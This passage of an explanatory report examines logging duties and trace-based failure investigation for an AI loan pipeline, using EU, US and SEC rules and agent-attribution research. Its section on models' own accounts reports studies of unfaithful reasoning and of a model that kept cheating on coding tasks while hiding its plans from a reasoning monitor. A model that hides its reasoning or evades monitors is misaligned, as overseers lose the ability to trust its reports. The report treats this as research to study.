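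The right to an explanation under Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, for example, entitles consumers to an explanation when a creditworthiness assessment involved automated processing. A declined borrower may therefore rely on that directive instead, but the lender would need much the same records.

### Two unfinished logging standards

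Two technical standards should make Article 12 more concrete. One, the international standard ISO/IEC 24970, describes when an AI system should log an event and what the entry should contain. Its November 2025 draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), groups the events that trigger logging under normal operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. These events include software errors, unusual inputs, the outcomes of users' requests, signs of bias and changes in a model's behaviour over time.

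This draft is more useful to the lender than the Act itself. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German technical association, lists the failed operation, retries, fallback mechanisms, escalation and recovery steps among the information to log. These would cover most of what happened between reader-a's time-out and reader-b's answer. The summary does not mention token counts. It also does not show which items the draft requires and which it only recommends, so fallbacks may be only recommended.

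The standard does not impose a fixed format, and its example data structure is optional. According to its introduction, developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running. This fairly describes the lender's position, since nobody would have thought to record "gross" or "net" before the first mistake.

The European standard EN 18229-1 connects logging to the AI Act. According to VDE, it covers how to use risk management to choose which events to log, which events help providers and deployers monitor the system, and what the instructions for use should contain. Following such a standard is voluntary, but if the EU cites it in its Official Journal, authorities presume that systems that follow it meet the corresponding requirements of the Act.

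Neither standard was final on 5 June 2026. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported on that date that 24970 had reached final draft and 18229-1 was at enquiry, the stage at which national bodies comment. The British version of 18229-1, BSI's *BS EN 18229-1 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), is a draft for comment dated 28 May. The German project page for 24970, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), still lists the standard under a final-draft number. The Commission must also publish guidance on monitoring after launch, with a template, by 2 September 2027, which would leave providers of credit systems three months to adapt.

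### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

In the US, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally requires a lender to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If the lender refuses consumer credit, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them, whatever technology it used. Saying that the applicant failed to meet internal standards or scored too low is not enough.

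These duties apply whether a rule, a model or a person makes the decision. But Regulation B distinguishes statistically sound credit scoring from all other methods, which it calls judgmental. A US lender with the same pipeline would have a judgmental system, because neither R-114 nor the reviewer's decision is a statistical score. The official commentary requires the reasons for a judgmental refusal to relate to factors that the person making the decision actually reviewed.

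The reviewer in the loan case looked at the payslip income, so the notice could give the reason "unable to verify income", a phrase from the regulation's sample form. That reason would describe what the reviewer considered, but the applicant would not learn that the pipeline had compared gross with net pay. Under the commentary, a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A notice can therefore comply without revealing the mistake, whereas the longer explanation under the EU rules could not.

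A letter written by a language model is at particular risk of breaking the accuracy requirement. If the model added "short employment history" because it often appears in refusals, the letter would give a reason that nobody had considered. The lender should have the reviewer choose reasons from a fixed list, store that choice, and check the letter against it before sending it.

For consumer credit, Regulation B also requires the lender to keep its records for 25 months after it notifies the applicant of the decision. These records include the application, the notice, the statement of reasons, and "any other written or recorded information used in evaluating the application". The €2,300 clearly falls under this phrase, because the reviewer used it. The entry for R-114 probably does too, because R-114 sent the case to the reviewer. A token count is covered only if somebody consulted it. A lender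 that learns an agency is investigating it must keep the records until the case is closed.

### What bank supervisors expect

SR 11-7, a 2011 letter from the Federal Reserve, was the main US guidance on models in banking until three agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026. The new letter, the Federal Reserve's *SR 26-2* (2026), also supersedes a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering.

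The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, excludes both fixed rules like R-114 and generative models like reader-b from its guidance *Model Risk Management* (2026). The guidance defines a "model" as a complex quantitative method based on statistical, economic or financial theory, so it still covers a conventional statistical credit score. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and the OCC will not criticise a bank for departing from it.

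The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that the excluded tools are still subject to the risk management and governance expectations that apply to banks in general. In April, the agencies planned to ask for public comments on banks' use of generative and agentic AI.

The OCC filled part of the gap on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. The name follows an executive order and covers everything that US law previously called artificial intelligence. The framework focuses mainly on generative and agentic systems, including those used for credit decisions. It classifies uses by the consequences of failure rather than by how advanced the technology is. For example, the OCC (2026) says that a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts.

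Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) stresses that the OCC's framework creates no enforceable requirements. The framework still shows what examiners may ask about. Under it, a bank may test its fallback processes, decide when a person must approve an output, and monitor both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. Its data governance may also cover data the system creates, such as prompts, outputs and logs. A bank that can't show an examiner its fallback rate would not break a rule, but it would have trouble answering basic questions about its fallback processes.

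### Records at broker-dealers

The rules for broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves, are older and more exact. Rule 17a-3 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) lists records that a firm must make, and Rule 17a-4 sets out how to keep them. A firm that used a language model to read customers' messages and a rule engine to check the resulting orders would have to record the terms of each order, when it received and entered the order, and who took it. It would generally have to keep these records for three years, and certain core records, such as ledgers, for six. All of these must be easily accessible for the first two years.

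The customer's message is also covered, because the firm must keep communications that relate to its business. It is less clear whether the model's internal answer counts as a communication. Neither rule mentions rule hits or model calls, so they cover only the parts of a trace that contain information the firm must record anyway.

Rule 17a-4 once required firms to store electronic records in a form that nobody could overwrite or erase. An amendment that the SEC adopted in 2022 added an alternative. A firm may now use storage that allows changes, if the system keeps a complete, time-stamped audit trail for the whole retention period. The trail has to include:

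- every modification and deletion;
- the date and time of each action that creates, changes or deletes a record;
- the identity of the person who did it, where applicable;
- any other information needed to show that the record is authentic and to re-create the original.

If an employee changed an order from 2,300 shares to 3,200, the system would have to keep both numbers, the time of the change and the employee's name. A hash chain alone would not be enough, because it can show that somebody altered the order but cannot recover the original. With either form of storage, the system must also automatically verify that it stores records completely and accurately, have a backup or similar redundancy, and be able to export records in a readable form.

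Here, "audit trail" means the history of changes to a stored record, which is narrower than its meaning in most writing about AI. It doesn't include the history of the decision, so a firm could fully comply with this part of the rule without knowing why its model misread a customer's message.

### What each duty covers

In this table, "required" means the text itself calls for the record, and "inferred" means an organisation would struggle to fulfil the duty without the record. "No" means there is no good argument for a duty. The EU entries assume that the lender's rules and models form one high-risk system.

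| Duty | Rule hits | Token usage | Fallbacks | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12: log events | Inferred | No, or weakly inferred | Inferred | Inferred; required for remote biometric identification |
| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26(6): keep logs for at least six months | Inferred, if logged | Inferred, if logged | Inferred, if logged | Inferred, if logged |
| AI Act, Article 73: report serious incidents | Inferred | No | Inferred | Inferred |
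| AI Act, Article 86: explain decisions | Inferred | No | Weakly inferred | Inferred |
| ISO/IEC 24970 (draft, voluntary) | Inferred | No | Named, perhaps only as a recommendation | Named as a trigger for logging |
| Regulation B: give reasons and keep records | Inferred | No | Inferred, if used in the evaluation | Required for the reasons and for recorded information the reviewer used |
| US model risk guidance (not binding) | Outside its scope | Outside its scope | Outside its scope | Outside its scope |
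| OCC framework for examiners (not binding) | Inferred | No | Suggested | Suggested |
| SEC Rules 17a-3 and 17a-4 | Inferred, if part of a required record | No | Inferred, if part of a required record | Required for who took an order; otherwise inferred |

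## Can investigators and auditors learn from a trace why a decision went wrong?

With a complete trace, an investigator can usually find the step where the loan application went wrong, and can often show that a different result at that step would have changed the outcome. Finding out why the step went wrong is much harder. The lender can reverse this refusal once it knows the step, but to prevent similar mistakes it also needs to know the cause.

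### Investigating the loan refusal

Suppose the applicant complains on 1 December and attaches the payslip. The investigator searches for application LN-20418, opens the automated trace and the linked trace of the review, and puts the recorded values in order. To find the first wrong value, the investigator has to compare each one with something outside the trace, which here is mainly the payslip:

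| Step | Recorded value | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application form | €3,200 gross | Gross pay on the payslip: €3,200 | Correct |
| Call to reader-a | None (time-out) | None possible | Unknown |
| Call to reader-b | €2,300 | Gross pay on the payslip: €3,200 | Wrong |
| R-114 | Fired | €900 is 28% of €3,200 | Correct for these inputs |
| Review | Declined | Reviewer's reason: income too low | Follows from the wrong figure |

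Reader-b's figure is the first wrong value, because the earlier time-out put no figure into the application. *From Anomalies to Failures* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recommends separating anomalies, which are surface irregularities, from errors that contributed to the bad outcome. The time-out is hard to classify. It caused the switch to reader-b, so it contributed to the refusal if reader-a would have read the payslip correctly, but the trace can't show whether it would have because it contains no answer from reader-a.

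The investigator then changes one step at a time and works out what would have followed:

| Change | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Reader-a answers in time | Unknown until someone runs reader-a on this payslip |
| Reader-b returns €3,200 | R-114 does not fire, and the application goes on without a review |
| R-114 has a threshold of 30% | R-114 does not fire, but the wrong income stays on file |
| The reviewer checks the payslip | The reviewer probably corrects the figure |

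The 10% threshold was not a mistake, even though a different threshold would have changed the outcome. The investigator therefore also needs a standard for what each step should have done.

Researchers who study failures of AI agents disagree about which step to blame when several could have prevented the failure. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, call an error decisive if correcting it would turn the failure into a success, and they blame the earliest such error. In the loan case, that is reader-b's misreading. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, make an exception for mistakes that a later step was responsible for catching. If the lender's procedures required the reviewer to compare the figure with the payslip, the decisive error under this definition is in the review. An auditor who reads a report about "the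 cause" of a refusal should therefore ask which definition its author used.

### Finding other applicants with the same problem

The same misreading may have affected other people, so the investigator can search for every payslip that this version of reader-b read with the prompt payslip-12. If the lender used that combination for 30 days, with 40 fallbacks a day, the search would return 1,200 payslips. At the 12% error rate in the earlier invented check, about 144 of them would have a wrong figure, though not all for the same reason.

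Opening 1,200 payslips takes a long time, so the investigator could start with those where the extracted figure is 60% to 85% of the declared income, because net pay often falls in that range. That search misses applicants who mistakenly declared their net pay. Their two figures agree, so R-114 does not fire and the lender assesses the application with an income that is too low. The investigator should therefore also check a random sample of the remaining payslips.

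Reader-b may make more errors than reader-a even if it is just as good a model, because it may get harder payslips. It receives a payslip only after reader-a has timed out, and long or badly scanned documents may cause more time-outs. A fair comparison needs both models to read the same payslips.

### What the trace settles and what it leaves open

The trace shows that reader-b replaced reader-a and returned €2,300, and that R-114 fired on this figure. With the payslip, the investigator can also show that the figure is the net pay.

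The trace does not show why reader-b chose that line. The prompt may have asked for "monthly pay" without specifying gross pay, the net amount may have been in bold at the bottom of the page, or the scan may have blurred the gross amount. The spans would look the same in all three cases.

The reviewer's part is even less clear. The case was open for 5 minutes and 45 seconds, from 09:15:20 to 09:21:05. The reviewer may have spent that time studying the payslip or talking to a colleague. If the case-management system recorded which documents the reviewer opened, the investigator could at least tell whether the payslip was one of them. Otherwise the investigator can only ask the reviewer, who by December may not remember one case among hundreds.

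Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view of tracing in general in *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents*. They list six questions an auditor might ask about a security incident, including how a risk entered the system and what triggered a dangerous action, and judge that ordinary traces help only partly with each. They did the scoring themselves, and they gave full marks on all six questions only to the format they propose.

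### Did the payslip support the figure?

The link in the lender's trace from the income check to reader-b's call shows that the figure influenced the decision, but not that the figure had a sound basis. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, bases its framework on this distinction. In one of its examples, a false entry in an agent's memory causes an action but supports no conclusion. None of the benchmarks it catalogues tests the whole chain from source to final output.

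To record what supports the figure, the lender needs to link it to a place in the document. Reader-b's answer could include the page, the line and the words beside the amount, so that a person or a simple program could check whether they fit the field `payslip_income`.

A pipeline can also avoid many such questions by copying facts with ordinary code. Microsoft (2026) describes a pipeline whose first pass uses no language model. Code copies known fields from the source records, and an automated test checks that each copy matches the original. The model then makes only the remaining judgments, and every output must trace to either a verified source or an explicit AI judgment. The lender could do this for applicants whose employers send payroll data electronically, and keep the language model for scanned payslips.

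Even a detailed link relies on the software's own report. Wong and Chen (2026) point out in *ExecWeave* that an agent's record of a command does not prove that the computer ran it. Their system also collects records from the operating system, such as which programs started and which files changed, and tries to match them to the agent's records. It connects a command to a program only if exactly one program fits, and labels the connection as inferred, not as proof of cause.

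In their tests, ExecWeave made no connection when it saw several matching programs, but it could connect the wrong one if the right one was missing from its records. Collecting the second set of records also slowed the three workloads, with median increases in running time ranging from 62% to 409%. The extra records would be hard to justify for the loan pipeline, which runs the same few steps each time, but would make more sense for an agent that can run commands and change files.

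### Replaying the decision

Replay means running a past decision again from its recorded inputs. The investigator can either feed reader-b's recorded answer into the later steps, which tests the rules without calling the model, or send the payslip to the model again.

R-114 should fire again when the investigator reruns it with the old bundle and the two recorded incomes. If it doesn't, an input is missing or a version has changed.

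A model call may give a different answer when repeated, even at temperature zero. The provider's servers process several customers' requests together, and the number of requests can change the order in which a computer adds numbers, which slightly changes the rounding. When two tokens are almost equally likely, this difference can change which one the model picks, and every later token then builds on a different text.

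Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab measured this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). An open model answered the same question 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different answers, the most common appearing 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. After He changed the calculations so that the number of requests no longer affected them, all the answers were the same. A lender that runs its own model could make the same change, but a customer of an outside provider usually can't. A payslip reading is shorter than those answers, so it has fewer places to diverge, but it may still diverge at an important digit.

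One replay therefore proves little. Even if the investigator sends the payslip to reader-b 20 times and gets €3,200 each time, the model could still misread it in up to 14% of calls. At that error rate, there is a 5% chance that 20 independent tries would show no error (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). The recorded answer remains the evidence of what happened on 17 November.

Repeated calls are more useful for comparing possible causes. If the prompt asked for "monthly pay", the investigator could change only that phrase and run each version 20 times, with results such as these:

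| Instruction | Calls | Answered €2,300 |
|---|---|---|
| "monthly pay" | 20 | 19 |
| "monthly gross pay" | 20 | 1 |

These invented results would show that the wording made a large difference for this payslip. The lender probably can't explain the misreading any further, but this is enough to justify a new prompt. The investigator should still test the new wording on other payslips, because it may cause mistakes on documents with several gross amounts.

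The lender should run such tests soon after a complaint, before the provider withdraws reader-b-2026-09-14.

### A replay test that exposed drifting explanations

Replay can also reveal faults before anyone complains. *Designing Trust-Aware Hybrid AI Systems with Deterministic Reasoning and LLM Explanations* describes a team that ran the same structured inputs through its system several times and compared hashes of the outputs. The decisions stayed the same, but the explanations varied. In one run, the decision was correct, but the language model gave a reason for it that appeared nowhere in the inputs.

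The team tightened its prompts and lowered the temperature, which reduced the variation but didn't remove it. It then moved all decisions into rules, which produced a record of the result, the rules that fired, the inputs used and the permitted reasons. The model could only put this record into words. A separate program rejected any explanation that changed the decision or added a reason.

To make the hashes comparable across runs, the team had to leave out time stamps and sort the fields in a fixed order. The tests also showed that a rule about high risk was mistakenly running before one that was supposed to force a refusal. Tests of the individual rules had missed this because each rule worked correctly by itself.

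The article shows that explanations can drift but does not report how often they did. The lender has reason to store the letter it sent, because if an employee asks the model to write the refusal again for the complaint file, the new letter may contain reasons that the applicant never received.

### Can software find the faulty step?

An investigator can go through the loan trace by hand, but agents may produce traces with dozens of long steps. Zhang and colleagues tested whether language models could find the fault. Their dataset, Who&When, has 184 failures from 127 systems in which several agents worked together on questions that often required web searches. Human experts marked the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step. The models' best accuracy was 53.5% in identifying the agent and 14.2% in identifying the step.

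In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) got similar results with a different task. They marked errors in 148 traces of agents that did research or repaired software, and asked models to find the errors. The best model scored 11%.

Later methods do better, partly because they trace how information moved. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first has a model map which steps used the results of earlier ones. The model then marks suspicious steps, follows their effects and chooses the error that best explains the failure. In one example, an agent retrieved a correct table of films at step 12. At step 16, another agent left out one film when it compared two rankings, and the answer given at step 19 was five instead of six. The method correctly chose step 16. The loan case is similar, since the payslip was correct but reader-b used it wrongly.

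Investigators may also need to know whether each step used its source faithfully, not just which steps are connected. Guo, Long and Zhang (2026) check both in *BLADE*. In the loan trace, the faithfulness check should flag the step from the payslip to reader-b's answer, but not the step from that answer to R-114, because R-114 correctly used the wrong figure it received. On four sets of failures, a map of connections alone gave mixed results, and adding the check raised the share of correctly located steps by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points.

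The contents of the trace also make a large difference. Chen and colleagues collected 220 failures with the full inputs of every step and descriptions of the system. Removing both reduced the share of decisive steps found by the best method for recorded traces from 30% to 17%. Letting the software rerun parts of the failed task raised the figure to 33%. The inputs mattered most, which is a strong argument for storing prompts and documents as well as answers.

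*AgentTrace* (Wang, 2026) finds faults without a language model. It builds a graph of how actions depend on each other, works backwards from the visible error, and ranks the earlier steps as possible causes. It ranked the true cause first in 94.9% of 550 invented failures, compared with 68.5% for GPT-4, and took 0.12 seconds per trace. But a version that used only each step's position reached 87.3%. Wang had put 60% of the faults at step 2 or 3, so a method could score well from position alone. Wang argues that early planning mistakes also do more damage in real systems. That may be true, but this test cannot show it because Wang chose where to put the faults.

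The table compares the main results for finding the exact step:

| Study | Failures | Simpler method or less data | Better method or more data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | 184 from Who&When | 17.9% (one reading of the trace) | 52.7% |
| Deng and colleagues | 300 with inserted errors | 69.7% (one reading of the trace) | 80.3% |
| Chen and colleagues | 220 that occurred naturally | 17% (outputs only) | 30%; 33% with reruns |
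| Wang | 550 invented | 87.3% (position only) | 94.9% |

Scores are much higher when researchers insert the error. The 300 failures in the second row come from Who&When Pro, a larger dataset. *ReCast* (2026) reports that the dataset's makers started with successful runs, added one error to each, and kept the runs that then failed. This gives a reliable answer key, but each failure has one known cause, and an inserted error may look out of place. Guo and colleagues found fields in the data that revealed the answer, and removed them before running their tests. In 636 of 811 runs of one system, the inserted step was the only one whose text differed from a separate log.

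The 52.7% result on natural failures is therefore a better guide to what an investigator can expect. The software identifies the wrong step almost half the time. An investigator can use its output to decide where to start reading, but the lender should not base a reply to an applicant on it.

### Scores that need a second look

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, show that such scores can easily mislead. On the test sets they examined, a rule that always chose the last step, without reading anything, was correct 67% to 96% of the time. They recommend reporting how far a method improves on the best rule of this kind. In the loan case, the similar rule "blame the last model that read the payslip" would be right, and a tool that does no better than that rule isn't worth buying.

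Their other result suggests that many failures don't come from a wrong decision. They replayed 596 failed conversations in which an agent served airline or retail customers, and looked for a step that had made success impossible. Only 66, or 11%, had one. In most of the others, the agent stopped before it had finished. The same would happen at a lender if nobody processed an application. The investigator would then have to look for a missing step instead of a wrong one.

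Results on TRAIL have also improved sharply. In *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 judge each span separately and added checks of the whole trace. On the research tasks, GPT-5.4 gave the right location and type for 62% of the errors it reported, compared with 15% when it read the whole trace at once. On the software tasks, the figures were 64% and 1%. This suggests that checking spans one by one works well for long traces.

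However, these percentages measure how many of the reported errors were correct, and leave out errors the method missed. A tool that reported only the ten most obvious errors could score very well. Madvil and colleagues work for Deepchecks, a company whose business is evaluating AI systems, which is another reason to ask for the share of errors found.

Reconstructing the whole chain from cause to failure is harder than naming one step. In tests by Yang and colleagues, the best system scored 51.6 out of 100 when approximate matches counted and 20.5 when they did not. It scored 2.0 for identifying the exact links between one error and the next. AI agents wrote the answer key, which only partly matched versions written by human experts, so the low scores may partly reflect disagreement about causes.

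Even so, an imperfect diagnosis can be useful. Yang and colleagues gave agents a second try at the failed tasks, with hints from the answer key. On customer-service tasks, 91.7% succeeded when the hint described what had gone wrong overall, compared with 77.8% after a general request to try again. On software repairs, the gain was small, and hints limited to the most important errors made the results worse. The samples had at most 36 tasks each, so these differences are only tentative evidence.

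### Is a model's own account evidence?

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. If reader-b had written "the amount at the bottom is what the employee receives each month, so I will use 2,300", the investigator would have an explanation. It would be useful, but it might leave out what determined the answer.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) tested models on multiple-choice questions. In the examples that came before each question, the right answer was always option A. This made the models more likely to choose A, even when it was wrong, but their written reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern.

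Training can widen the gap between a model's written reasoning and its behaviour. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) penalised a model when its written reasoning revealed plans to cheat on programming tasks. With enough of this training, its reasoning no longer revealed these plans, but the model continued to cheat. A lender's pipeline should therefore use ordinary code to record facts such as a missing payslip page, whether or not the model mentions them.

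There is still a good case for keeping written reasoning. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that models need to write out intermediate steps to solve some hard problems. The text then contains part of the work that produced the answer. They also warn that changes in training could remove this advantage. The argument is weaker for a payslip, because a model can probably choose an amount without writing anything first.

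The investigator can treat the account as a lead and test it. If reader-b's reasoning mentioned the position of the net amount, the investigator could move that line to the middle of the page and run the model again. If the answers changed to €3,200, the account would have some support. If they stayed at €2,300, position was probably not the reason. If the trace contains no explanation, its absence isn't evidence for or against any particular cause.

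Asking the model in December why it read net pay is much less useful. The question starts a new call, and the only information the model has about the old one is the text in the prompt. It will usually produce a plausible answer, but it might produce a different one if the investigator asked again. The lender should label such an answer with the date it was produced and keep it separate from the original record.

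### Do fuller records help people find mistakes?

Finding faults in traces is slow, even for experts. The three experts who labelled Who&When spent 84 hours on 184 failures, or about 27 minutes per failure. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and sometimes disagreed about those. Chen and colleagues gave their experts fuller traces. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the experts' agreement was 0.72 for the responsible component and 0.64 for the exact step. The two studies used different failures and measures, so we can't tell from them whether the fuller traces helped.

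A loan reviewer has less time than these experts and often doesn't know that anything is wrong. Experiments with other kinds of decisions suggest that more information may not help. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021), people estimated apartment prices with the help of a statistical model. Some participants saw how the model calculated its prediction, while others saw only the result. Those who saw the calculation were worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to look at.

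*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations of an AI system's recommendations on three tasks. The explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong, and did not improve the combined result of person and AI. A detailed trace next to the lender's €2,300 figure could similarly make the figure look more reliable without leading anyone to open the payslip.

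Neither experiment used traces, and the participants were not loan reviewers. Direct evidence is scarce. Wong and Chen, for example, state that they did not measure whether ExecWeave helps people debug software. The finding that software locates more faults with fuller records doesn't show that people would too, because people can get tired or skip a long page.

The lender could run its own test with old payslips whose correct figures it knows. Reviewers would see some cases with only the extracted income, some with the full trace, and some with the extracted income next to the relevant line of the payslip. The lender should count how many wrong figures reviewers correct and how many right ones they change, and ask how confident they were in each case. If the full trace makes reviewers more confident but no more accurate, the lender should keep it for investigators and show reviewers the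 payslip line instead.
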